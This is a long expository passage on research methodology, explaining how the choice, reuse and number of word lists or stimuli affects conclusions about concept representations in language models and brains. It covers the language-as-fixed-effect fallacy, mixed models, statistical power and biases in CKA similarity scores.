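A permutation test like this only reshuffles the words on the lists, so it can't show whether other insects would have given the same answer. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, made this point after collecting 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement. Seven of the papers reused words from earlier bias research, and six took them from the social sciences. Some lists partly built in the result they were supposed to measure. One for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which guarantees some association between housework and women.

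A scholar might want to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. To test how much the answer depends on the choice of word list, one study trained word vectors on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, using 20 resamples of each. It then measured how close six published lists of words for women were to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for romance but widely varying results for history and biography, so the scholar would find a large difference between the genres with some lists and no significant difference with others.

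One of the six lists consists of words such as "baker", "nanny" and "socialite", so some of the disagreement arises because the lists hardly define the same concept. A researcher could have spotted that by reading them. Other cases are harder to spot. Antoniak and Mimno also calculated how far apart two lists lie along the direction that runs between them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| First list | Second list | Separation |
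|---|---|---|
| sister, mother, aunt… | brother, father, uncle… | 0.909 |
| countrywoman, sororal, witches… | countryman, fraternal, wizards… | 0.375 |
| Black surnames: harris, robinson, howard… | White surnames: harris, nelson, robinson… | 0.050 |

The first two rows are both meant to capture gender. The surnames in the last row come from US data and overlap so much that they barely distinguish the groups.

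Even the pairing of the words can matter. An earlier method identifies a gender direction by subtracting the vectors in pairs such as "man" and "woman" and finding the main axis of the differences. One axis clearly dominated with the original pairs, but not when Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairing while keeping every word. For pairs about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffling produced an axis that explained more of the variance than the sensible pairing did.

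These experiments used older models that give each word one fixed vector. Most were trained on small collections of text, which makes individual vectors noisy. But the results also varied between word lists in a large model trained on Google News. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) cites the study as one of several that found bias measures brittle, and adds that researchers have not agreed on what evidence is needed to trust such a measure. Errors in the code also caused some published bias scores to disagree.

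Newer models are not immune: in Mathewson's study, the Swadesh list's standing also depended on which other words he compared it with.

### Categories from psychology

In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch asked people how good an example of a category various items are. People rated a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. For *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic lists from psychology, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The lists contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and birds. That total is the sum of the three lists (48, 552 and 449), so words that appear on more than one list seem to be counted more than once.

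Shani and colleagues tested more than 40 language models. They grouped the words with k-means, an algorithm that divides vectors into a chosen number of clusters to minimise the squared distances from each cluster's centre. They compared the clusters with the human categories, using a score that is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The models' input vectors scored about 0.45 on average and their best layers about 0.55. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

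The scores for the best layers are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each layer by its score on the same items. Choosing the layer on half of the categories and testing it on the others would avoid this. The items also favour a good result, because psychologists picked them as examples of familiar categories, which leaves out the many words that belong to no obvious category, such as "reason" or "although". The result is good evidence that models group words from familiar categories such as furniture, but weaker evidence about how they organise vocabulary in general.

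The models did worse on the second test. For each item, Shani and colleagues took the cosine between its vector and the vector for its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated these cosines with people's typicality ratings. BERT's correlation was 0.38, and most text-generating models were below 0.15. Here the choice of items makes the result more convincing, because the lists were designed to bring out typicality and the models still showed little of it. But the measure is crude, and a model might encode typicality in a way that a single cosine with the category name doesn't pick up.

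Their most striking claim is that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. The score behind it adds two terms:

L = complexity + distortion

Complexity is the average number of bits of information that knowing an item's group gives about which item it is. For n items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, it equals log₂ n − (1/n) Σ nᵢ log₂ nᵢ. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. A grouping with a lower L counts as more efficient. The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories for every number of clusters that the researchers tried.

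The comparison seems to favour the k-means clusters over the human categories. The human data are categories and ratings, with no vectors, so the distortion of a human category apparently has to be calculated from the model's vectors. K-means chooses its clusters to make the distances between those same vectors small within each cluster.

Suppose a model represents "robin" as 1, "sparrow" as 2, "penguin" as 8 and "trout" as 9, with the values mostly reflecting how closely each animal is associated with water. People group the three birds together and leave the trout on its own, but k-means groups the penguin with the trout.

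| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: robin, sparrow, penguin / trout | 0.81 | 7.17 | 7.98 |
| K-means: robin, sparrow / penguin, trout | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The human grouping looks inefficient only because it disagrees with the model's vectors. With vectors derived from people's similarity judgements, the human categories might well look more efficient than the model's. The models' lower L is therefore weak evidence that people and models follow different strategies. The agreement on categories and the weak typicality correlations are better supported because they do not depend on L.

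Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training and found that most of its agreement with human categories appeared early. This adds a good deal of evidence about how the grouping develops in that model, but none about words outside the three lists.

### Thirty papers on 92 images

Releasing the digitised lists helps other researchers, who will probably reuse them. Neuroscience has already had trouble with this sort of reuse. In 2008 Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared brain activity in people and monkeys looking at the same 92 images of animals, people, places and things, and found a striking similarity. The study also introduced representational similarity analysis. A widely cited 2014 study used the same images to make its results comparable, and released its brain recordings publicly. *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data* (Grootswagers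 and Robinson, 2021) counted over 30 papers based on these images or recordings.

Any peculiarity of the 92 images affects all the papers at once, even though each decision to reuse the images was sensible. The set includes a picture of hair under human bodies and a cut-out figurine of a wolf under animate things. More seriously, many of the animate images contain faces, which look alike. Brain responses to this set separate animate from inanimate things very clearly, but Grootswagers and Robinson report that the separation is less prominent in studies that control for such visual differences. Part of the well-known separation may therefore be due to faces and shapes.

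Because the images stayed the same, more participants, better scanners or new methods of analysis would not have revealed whether the results depended on those images. Many of the papers were developing new methods. If researchers try several versions of a method on the same recordings and publish the one that works best, they may pick one that suits those recordings particularly well. The next team then adopts it and tests it on the same recordings. Grootswagers and Robinson call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits the quirks of its training data.

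They don't dispute any particular finding, and they support sharing data. One of their suggestions is to use old recordings as a pilot and then collect new ones with different images. Lederman and Mahowald took a similar approach with language models when they extended an earlier list of concepts.

### Other ways to choose items

One alternative is to define the population first and then sample from it. For objects, researchers can sample from THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts and more than 26,000 photographs that Hebart and colleagues published in 2019. They started from concrete nouns in American English and kept those for things that people can picture and name. A researcher who draws 100 of these concepts at random can generalise to the whole database, with a margin of error, which isn't possible with 100 hand-picked words.

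The database's 1,854 concepts form 1,717,731 pairs, compared with 4,186 for 92 images, so collecting human similarity ratings for every pair is hardly feasible. Translating the concepts into Mathewson's 135 languages would take about 250,000 word forms. The database also has no verbs or abstract nouns, and its requirement that people can name an object excludes some awkward cases, much as Swadesh's criteria did. These limits are easy to see, however. For multilingual work, the loanword project's 1,460 meanings may be a better starting point, because they already have translations in 41 languages and researchers could draw a fixed number from each of their 24 semantic fields.

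Matching is more useful for testing whether two kinds of word differ. The researcher pairs each word of one kind with a word of the other that has about the same frequency, length and concreteness (how far a word refers to something one can perceive). Antoniak and Mimno cite work showing that WEAT needs paired words of similar frequency, and that researchers can choose words that produce a desired result. Matching the words would prevent researchers from doing this.

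Matching quickly shrinks a word list, because few nouns are as short, common and concrete as "water". Items without a match are dropped, and those that remain may not be typical of their kind. The match may also hold in only one language, since two words that are equally frequent in English may not be equally frequent in Yoruba, and many languages have no concreteness ratings to match on. Matching can also remove part of a real effect. If languages give basic meanings short words because they are basic, then comparing only words of equal length hides some of the difference between basic words and others. Reporting the difference both with and without matching is therefore useful.

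A third approach is to look for items on which models disagree. If two models give the same answer for 95 of 100 ordinary items, only the other five can show which model is more like people. In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte proposed constructing such items, which they called controversial stimuli. They adjusted the pixels of an image until one digit-recognition network confidently classified it as, for example, a handwritten 3 and another as a 7, and then asked people what they saw. Golan and other colleagues later tested nine language models in the same way, using pairs of sentences that two models ranked differently by likelihood. GPT-2 matched people's choices best, though it too made clear mistakes. For concept vectors, one could look for words such as "bat", which one model might place nearer to "bird" and another nearer to "mouse".

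Choosing items on which the models disagree is an efficient way to compare them, but a poor way to measure how good any of them is, because the items are deliberately unusual. A model that is right on 60% of these items might be right on nearly all ordinary ones. The method also misses errors that all the models share, because it leaves out items on which they agree. It takes continuing effort too. Nine models make 36 pairs, each of which needs its own items and new human judgements, and a tenth model would add nine more pairs.

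## Treating the items as a sample

Drawing words at random from a larger database gives a correct margin of error only if the statistics also treat the words as a sample. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1960s, because their usual tests treated the people in an experiment as a sample but the words as if there were no others.

### Two researchers, opposite results

Coleman raised the problem in 1964, and the psychologist Herbert Clark made it famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Ball, Chen and Herley retell the thought experiment behind it in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024). Two researchers want to know whether people do better at a task such as typing with nouns or with verbs. In fact, there is no difference. One researcher draws some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people, and finds that they do significantly better with nouns. The other draws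 different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs.

Both results may be repeatable with new participants, as long as the words stay the same. But it is a mistake to draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general from these words.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily this happens. Suppose nouns and verbs take equally long to type on average, but individual words differ with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. With 20 nouns and 20 verbs, the random choice of words alone makes the difference between the two averages vary with a standard deviation of 50 × √(2/20), or about 16 milliseconds. If 100 people type the words, and their individual noun–verb differences have a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, the standard error across people is 30/√100 = 3 milliseconds. A test across people then counts any gap above about 6 milliseconds as significant. The choice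 of words produces a gap that large about 70% of the time, so two researchers, each choosing their own words, would reach opposite significant results in roughly a quarter of cases. Testing more people makes this worse, because smaller accidental gaps then become significant.

The researchers treated the words as a fixed effect, but their claim required treating them as a random effect. The right choice depends on the claim. *Independence and generalizability in linguistics* (Winter and Grice, 2021) gives the example of dialects, which are a fixed effect in a study about those particular dialects and a random effect in a study that generalises across dialects. A list of 101 words can likewise be either, depending on whether the study generalises beyond those words.

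### From min F′ to mixed models

Clark's remedy combines two tests. The first averages each person's results over the words and compares the noun–verb difference with the variation among people, which gives a ratio called F₁. The other averages each word's results over the people and compares the difference with the variation among words, which gives F₂. Then

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

This is the same as 1/min F′ = 1/F₁ + 1/F₂, so the formula adds up the two sources of error, and min F′ is always smaller than either F. With 40 people, 20 nouns and 20 verbs, F₁ = 5 and F₂ = 5 would each be significant alone (p ≈ 0.03), but min F′ would be 2.5, which is not significant (p ≈ 0.12).

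Many psychologists nevertheless reported F₁ and F₂ separately and claimed a general effect if both were significant. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* explains that this isn't enough, for the reason in the example. Schuurman (2011) describes an experiment in which an effect was significant by F₁ and marginally significant by F₂, but had a p-value of 0.195 by min F′. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that using F₁ or F₂ alone can produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. They also showed that min F′ is very conservative when words differ little, or when people differ little in the size of the effect. This is because min F′ counts random measurement noise twice, once through F₁ and once through F₂.

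Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, argues for replacing these tests with multilevel models, also called mixed models, which estimate all the sources of variation at once. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether translations agree more for one group of concepts than for another. Let s(c, ℓ) be the similarity between the vector for concept c in language ℓ and the concept's average vector over all languages. A suitable model is

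s(c, ℓ) = β₀ + β₁x(c) + a(c) + b(ℓ) + d(ℓ)x(c) + ε(c, ℓ)

Here x(c) is ½ for concepts in one group and −½ for those in the other, so β₁ is the difference between the groups. The term a(c) is how far a concept lies above or below its group's average, and b(ℓ) does the same for languages. The term d(ℓ) allows the difference between the groups to be larger in some languages than in others, and ε(c, ℓ) is what remains. The researcher doesn't estimate each a, b and d freely, but treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates the variances. Statisticians call the concept and language effects crossed, because every concept appears in every language. In the statistics program R, the whole model is one line:

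`s ~ x + (1 | concept) + (1 + x | language)`

Leaving out one of these terms can make a result look far more certain than it is. Winter and Grice illustrate this with 28 data points from only four people. A simple regression treats them as 28 independent observations and gives a narrow interval for the slope. The interval becomes far wider when the model lets each person have their own slope.

A mixed model accounts only for the variation the researcher includes in it, and it can't estimate variation that the study never sampled. If every word appears in the same carrier sentence, for instance, the data can't show how much the results vary between sentences. Related or neighbouring languages resemble each other, so 135 languages are not 135 independent observations, and Winter and Grice recommend adding random effects for language families and regions.

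### More languages don't make up for few words

The model also shows how precise a study can be. For n concepts in each group and L languages, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

SE = √( 2σₐ²/n + σ_d²/L + 2σ_ε²/(nL) )

where σₐ, σ_d and σ_ε are the standard deviations of a, d and ε. This is a rewritten form of the expression that Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, derive for experiments in which every participant responds to every item but each item belongs to only one group. In a study of language models, the languages take the place of the participants.

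Only the last two terms shrink as the researcher adds languages. If concepts differ with a standard deviation of 0.17 and each group has 10 words, the standard error is at least 0.17 × √(2/10), or 0.076, however many languages there are. The table assumes σ_d = 0.10 and σ_ε = 0.20:

| Languages | SE with 10 words per group | SE with 145 words per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.050 |
| 135 | 0.077 | 0.022 |
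| 1,000 | 0.076 | 0.020 |
| No limit | 0.076 | 0.020 |

Going from 135 languages to 1,000 would take a lot of work and barely reduce the standard error for the shorter list. To reduce it to 0.02, the researcher needs 2 × (0.17/0.02)², or about 145 words per group. With 10 words per group, a real difference of 0.10 between the groups would reach significance only about a quarter of the time.

The chance that a study detects a real effect is its power. Many researchers assume that enough participants will eventually bring the power close to 1, but Judd and colleagues show that a fixed number of items usually keeps it below that. They plot the power to detect a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) with 8 or 32 items in total, when differences between items account for 10% or 30% of the variance. Their formula gives roughly these limits for an unlimited number of participants:

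| Items in total | Items account for 10% of variance | Items account for 30% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 46% | 20% |
| 32 | 99% | 70% |

With 8 quite varied items, a study would miss a medium-sized effect four times out of five, however many people it tested. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items. If participants and items contribute about equally to the variation, they advise adding to whichever sample is smaller. For multilingual studies with 135 languages and a handful of words per category, this means adding words.

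Another way to gain power is to make the items more alike. For example, researchers who study face perception often edit out beards and other distinctive features. Judd and colleagues point out that the results then apply only to faces edited in the same way. Similarly, restricting a word list to short, concrete, common nouns increases precision, but the results then apply only to nouns of that kind.

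### The fallacy in language-model tests

Researchers have recently found the same mistake in tests of what language models can do. Ball and colleagues gave GPT-4, one of the leading models at the time, random lists made up of two words and asked how often one of them appeared. For lists of 20 words, they tried four versions of the task, with 500 lists for each:

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
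| "Mango" and "peach", equally likely | 48.2% |
| "Airedale" and "aspidistra", equally likely | 29.6% |
| "Mango" and "peach", with 70% "mango" | 30.8% |
| "Mango" and "peach", equally likely, question reworded | 76.2% |

The usual formula gives the first figure a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That margin covers the variation between random lists of "mango" and "peach" with the same question, but not the effect of using other words or rewording the question, which changed the result by far more. Ball and colleagues therefore treat such margins as a lower limit on the real uncertainty. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the formula leaves out the same variation for newer models.

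Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined the better-known GSM-Symbolic study, which took 100 school mathematics problems and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. All 25 models tested did worse overall on the variants, and the study concluded that language models lack genuine mathematical reasoning. But the 5,000 variants aren't independent, because they come from only 100 problems, and a model that can't solve one variant of a problem will often fail on the others.

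Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models with a mixed model that gave each problem its own level of difficulty. They calculated p-values by resampling the problems, each with all its variants, 2,000 times. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, half of those 8 changes were no longer significant.

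A non-significant result doesn't show that a model performed equally well on the variants, since 100 problems may be too few to detect a small drop. But a decline across many models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same problems. If the new numbers happened to make those problems harder, every model would tend to do worse.

A mixed model doesn't necessarily include the items as random effects. Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, begin with Clark's fallacy and then compare how well nine models detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets. Their analysis has random effects for the models and their three architectures. But it uses one overall score per model for each task, which averages over the tweets, so it can't estimate the variation between tweets. The results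 can support a claim about other models of these kinds on the same collection of tweets, but the analysis doesn't measure how much the results would change with a new collection.

### 5,050 pairs from 101 words

Concept studies have a further problem when they analyse pairs of words, as Mathewson did with his 5,050 pairs, because pairs that share a word are not independent. If the model has an odd vector for "louse", perhaps because the word is rare in its training data, that vector will distort all 100 distances from "louse".

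A simple model shows how much this matters. Write the distance between words i and j as

D(i, j) = m + u(i) + u(j) + e(i, j)

where m is the overall average, u is how far a word tends to lie from other words, and e is specific to the pair. Let σᵤ² and σₑ² be the variances of u and e. With n words, the variance of the average distance is

4σᵤ²/n + 2σₑ²/(n(n − 1))

If half the variance in the distances comes from the individual words and the other half is specific to each pair, the 5,050 pairs estimate the average distance only as precisely as 100 independent pairs would. A researcher who treated all 5,050 as independent would report a standard error about seven times too small. Even if the words account for only a tenth of the variance, the pairs are equivalent to about 460 independent ones.

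One way to test whether two distance tables are related is the Mantel test, which shuffles whole words instead of pairs. The researcher keeps one table as it is, randomly reassigns the word labels on the other, and moves each word's row and column together, so an odd word stays odd in all its pairs. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the two tables agree at least as well as they did before shuffling.

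Among the four words from the first section, the two same-category pairs, dog–wolf and cup–stone, have the smallest of the six distances. If the pairs were independent, there would be 15 equally likely ways to choose two of them, so p would be 1/15, or 0.07. But there are only three ways to sort four words into two categories of two, so the correct p is 1/3. The other 12 choices, such as dog–wolf with dog–cup, use one word twice, so they can't sort the four words into two pairs.

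Shuffling tests whether there is an association but doesn't give a margin of error for its size. The bootstrap can estimate one by treating the word list as a stand-in for the population. The researcher repeatedly draws 101 words at random from a list of 101, with replacement, so some words appear more than once and others not at all. Each new list contains about 64 different words on average. The researcher recalculates the result for each list, and the spread of the results estimates how much the finding would vary with new words. Two copies of the same word have a distance of zero, so the researcher leaves those pairs out.

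### Resampling words and languages together

Most claims are meant to cover new languages, models or people as well as new words, so a researcher may want to resample these along with the words. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, worked out how to do this for representational similarity analysis, with brain recordings in mind. They call the items "conditions" and the people or animals "subjects".

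The obvious method is to draw new subjects and new items at the same time, but this overstates the uncertainty. Schütt and colleagues found that it counts the measurement noise three times, once with the subjects, once with the items and once on its own. Their correction combines three bootstraps:

corrected variance = 2 × (variance from resampling subjects + variance from resampling items) − variance from resampling both

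For example, suppose subjects contribute a variance of 4, items 9 and noise 2, so the true total is 15. Resampling only subjects gives 4 + 2 = 6, and resampling only items gives 9 + 2 = 11. Resampling both gives 4 + 9 + 3 × 2 = 19. The corrected figure is 2 × (6 + 11) − 19 = 15, which matches the true total.

Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that predicted brain responses equally well over a pool of 1,000 items, then ran simulated experiments on smaller samples from the pool. Tests that allowed for variation among subjects but not items should have found a difference 5% of the time. Instead, their false-positive rate rose with the number of subjects and reached 60% at 40 subjects, as expected from Clark's argument. The false-positive rate stayed below 5% for tests that resampled items.

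In their simulations, the corrected method was accurate with at least about 20 subjects and 40 items. They also checked item resampling on brain scans of five people who had seen 50 images, and the corrected two-factor method on recordings from mice. With fewer than about 40 items, resampling items tended to overestimate the uncertainty, which makes false positives less likely but real effects harder to detect. A list of 101 words is well above this threshold, and a list of 11 colour terms is well below it. The method should also work with languages in place of subjects, although one would probably have to resample whole language families, because related languages are not independent.

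A significant correlation between two distance tables is a modest result. Schütt and colleagues point out that very different systems tend to give positively correlated tables, because physically similar items are close together in almost any of them. They recommend comparing several candidate models with one another and with the best score the noise in the data allows.

### A coefficient for generalisability

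Researchers often use a word list to rank things, for example to find out which of ten models has the most similar vectors for translations. They then want to know whether the ranking would survive a new list. Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed a measure for this kind of question, originally for tests and ratings of people. The generalisability coefficient is the share of the variance in the scores that reflects real differences between the things being ranked:

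G = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MI²/n)

Here σ_M² is the variance between models in their average scores over the whole population of words. The term σ_MI² is the variance from some words suiting one model and other words suiting another, plus random noise, and n is the number of words tested. G ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the model-by-word differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, so the variances are 0.0004 and 0.01. With 11 words, G is 0.31, so most of the differences between the models' scores come from the choice of words. G rises to 0.80 with 101 words and reaches 0.90 with 225.

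Some words get higher scores than others in every model. The formula leaves this out because it doesn't affect the ranking when all the models receive the same list. If each model had its own list of 101 words, a standard deviation of 0.17 between words would lower G from 0.80 to 0.51. This is a strong argument for using the same list when comparing models, even if the list is a poor sample of concepts in general.

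The researcher can add other sources of variation in the same way. If each word appears in k carrier sentences, the coefficient becomes

G = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MI²/n + σ_MS²/k + σ_MIS²/(nk))

where σ_MS² covers sentences that suit some models better than others, and σ_MIS² covers particular combinations of model, word and sentence, including noise. The term σ_MI² now covers only the model-by-word differences that persist across sentences. As with the standard error, increasing n can't reduce the sentence term.

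A value of G applies to only one kind of ranking. In a study that ranks concepts by how well their translations agree, the concepts take the place of the models, and the languages take the place of the words. If such a ranking had a G of 0.95 with 135 languages, the order of these 101 concepts would be reliable, but we still wouldn't know whether the difference between, say, nature words and pronouns would hold for other nature words and pronouns.

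### When the items are not a random sample

In 1976 Wike and Church objected to Clark's advice, arguing against treating words as random effects as a matter of course. The same issue of the journal carried a *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* (1976). The objection is plainly right if the items make up the whole population. Schütt and colleagues give the example of a study of how the brain represents finger movements, where "there are no other fingers to generalize to" because the study tested all five.

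The 11 basic colour terms of English are a similar case if the claim is only about those 11. A claim about other languages must also account for Russian, which has two basic terms for what English speakers call blue. Even when the set of items is complete, the languages, models and carrier sentences may be samples.

Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, raised a different objection, which Schuurman summarises. Clark's argument assumes that researchers draw the words for each condition independently at random. In practice, researchers often match the words on frequency and length, or counterbalance them so that each word appears in one condition for half the participants and in the other for the rest. Both methods greatly reduce accidental differences between conditions. If researchers have done this carefully, Raaijmakers and colleagues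 consider F₁ sufficient. Otherwise they recommend min F′. In neither case do they see a justification for requiring F₁ and F₂ each to be significant.

Matching helps. In the earlier example with 10 words per group, suppose the researcher pairs each word with a similar one from the other group, and the scores within pairs correlate at 0.75. The lowest possible standard error falls by half, from 0.076 to 0.038, and reaching 0.02 takes about 37 pairs instead of 145 words per group. But the remaining 0.038 comes from the choice of words, so adding languages will not reduce it. Counterbalancing has a similar limit. If the same words appear in two carrier sentences, differences between words cancel out, but changing the sentence may affect some words more than others. Judd and colleagues' formula for this design includes a term for that variation. So F₁ is sufficient only if the effect is about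 the same for every word, which the researcher has to check by looking at how the effect varies between words.

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni widened Clark's argument in "The generalizability crisis", which circulated from 2020. As Winter and Grice summarise it, researchers often make broader verbal claims than their studies support because they ignore sources of variation that plausibly matter. Winter and Grice illustrate this with the claim that younger people swear more than older people. A few young people who swear constantly could produce this result, as could one fashionable swear word, and an analysis of the totals would miss both possibilities.

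In a reply, Lakens, Uygun Tunç and Tunç denied that there is a crisis. They argued that many experiments test a theory's prediction rather than estimate an average over all possible stimuli. This is a fair defence of some word-list studies, such as one that checks whether a model's vectors diverge across languages even for "hand" and "water". It doesn't apply to a study that presents an average over 101 words as a fact about concepts, because that study is estimating such an average.

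A commentary on Yarkoni's article raises the objection that matters most for concept research, which is that random effects do not correct for biased selection of items. For example, an effect might vary between items according to a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that on average there is no effect. A researcher then keeps only the items with a positive effect, perhaps without realising it, because those seemed like good examples. The selected items have an average effect of √(2/π), or 0.80, and a variance of 1 − 2/π, or about 36% of the original variance. A mixed model will therefore find a large effect with little variation between items. With 20 such items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, although the true average is 0. With 100 items selected in the same way, the interval narrows to between 0.68 and 0.92 and still excludes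 the true average.

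## How the number of items affects similarity scores

A small sample of items can give a misleading result even if it is random. Some popular scores for comparing two models go up as the list gets shorter, whether or not the models have anything in common. Bootstrapping the items doesn't remove this bias, because each resampled list is as short as the original.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how alike two systems' activations are for the same items. For the usual linear version, the researcher centres each system's vectors and takes the dot product of every item with every other item and with itself. For the four centred words from the first section, this gives:

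| | dog | wolf | cup | stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5 | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| wolf | 3 | 5 | −6 | −2 |
| cup | −2 | −6 | 8 | 0 |
| stone | −6 | −2 | 0 | 8 |

CKA is the cosine between two such tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Here Kᵢⱼ is the entry for items i and j in one system's table, and Lᵢⱼ is the corresponding entry in the other's. The score runs from 0 to 1. Like RSA, it can compare models with different numbers of values per item.

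If a second model has exactly the same table, CKA is 1. If we shuffle the labels in the second table, so that "dog" in one model might correspond to "stone" in the other, CKA still averages 0.63 over all 24 ways of assigning the labels. This is mainly because an item's dot product with itself is always positive, so the diagonals of the two tables resemble each other even when the items don't match.

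The effect is much larger with high-dimensional random vectors. Take two unrelated systems that each give n items p independent random values with mean 0 and variance 1. An item's dot product with itself is about p, while its dot product with another item is around 0, with a standard deviation of √p. The squares of the entries therefore add up to about np² on the diagonal and n²p elsewhere, or np(p + n) in total. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives about np² from the diagonals, and the other products cancel out on average. So for unrelated systems

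CKA ≈ np² / (np(p + n)) = p / (p + n)

| Items | CKA with 1,024 dimensions | CKA with 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On a list of 101 words, two models could get a CKA score of 0.91 even if their representations have nothing in common. Wider models also get higher scores, which can easily be mistaken for evidence that larger models have more in common.

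Real activations are usually less extreme than random ones, because they vary mostly along a few directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all random pairings of the items:

average CKA = √(d₁d₂) / (n − 1)

The d's are the effective dimensions of the two systems on those items. Each d is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ's are the variances along the principal components. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and grows as the variance spreads across more directions. Two models with an effective dimension of 20 on 101 words have a baseline of 0.20, far below 0.91. Researchers therefore need to calculate the baseline from their own activations. Mathewson's convergence scores average cosines rather than using CKA, so this inflation doesn't apply to them.

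### Correcting for items and for neurons

Since most of the trouble comes from the diagonal, the standard correction sets it to zero. Each remaining entry a(i, j) then becomes

a(i, j) − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2))

where rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of the whole table. The cosine between two tables adjusted in this way is called debiased CKA. It can be negative, and its average over random pairings is zero. Shi and colleagues also give its standard deviation over those pairings, √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.014 for 101 items and 0.15 for 11. A debiased score of 0.2 for 11 colour terms could easily be chance. (RSA normally leaves out the diagonal as well, so its average over random pairings is also zero.)

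Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how much the correction can matter. They compared brain scans of three people who had seen images from 720 categories with the layers of two image-recognition networks, then shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the images. The uncorrected score hardly fell, while debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for the matched ones in some visual areas. Only the debiased scores reproduced the well-known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early network layers. With magnetic recordings of brain activity, the uncorrected score was about the same for matched and shuffled data, and the debiased score showed no similarity.

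The same problem can occur in language-model research. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to the vectors or shuffling the items raised uncorrected CKA, although neither makes two models more alike.

Debiased CKA corrects for the number of items but not for the number of neurons. Brain recordings cover only a small fraction of the neurons in an area, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that debiased CKA is then too low. It shrinks by a factor of about

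1 / √((1 + (d₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (d₂ − 1)/q₂))

where q is the number of neurons in each recording and d is now the effective dimension with unlimited data. Two identical systems with 300 effective dimensions would score 0.40 instead of 1 if the researcher recorded 200 neurons from each. The remedy is to leave out products in which the same neuron appears twice, just as the first correction leaves out products of an item with itself. In monkeys, this gave scores close to the correct value of 1 for two sets of electrodes in the same brain area, while the older versions fell well short.

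Chun and colleagues also object to how Murphy and colleagues interpreted their test on random data. Debiased CKA is zero on random data regardless of the number of neurons, but only because the true similarity is zero. If two systems are similar, the number of neurons still affects the score. This matters less for language models, because a researcher can record every value in a layer.

Some bias remains even after both corrections. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. It recommends a related distance, the sum of the squared differences between the two tables, which does have an unbiased estimator. That estimator's error depends on 1/n + 1/q₁ + 1/q₂, where n is the number of items and q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of values from each model. With 101 items and 4,096 values from each model, about 95% of that sum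 comes from the items, so wider models would hardly improve the estimate. The rate at which the error shrinks doesn't depend on how complex the population of items is.

### Counting shared neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score avoids much of this by ignoring distances. For each item, the researcher finds the k nearest other items in each model and counts how many appear in both sets:

score = average over items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

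A score of 1 means that every item has the same k neighbours in both models. If the models are unrelated, each neighbour in one has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in the other, where n is the number of items. This is the chance level, and it depends on the length of the list but not on the width of the models. With k = 10, it is 0.01 for 1,024 items and 0.10 for 101. For 11 colour terms it is 1, because each colour's ten neighbours must be the ten other colours.

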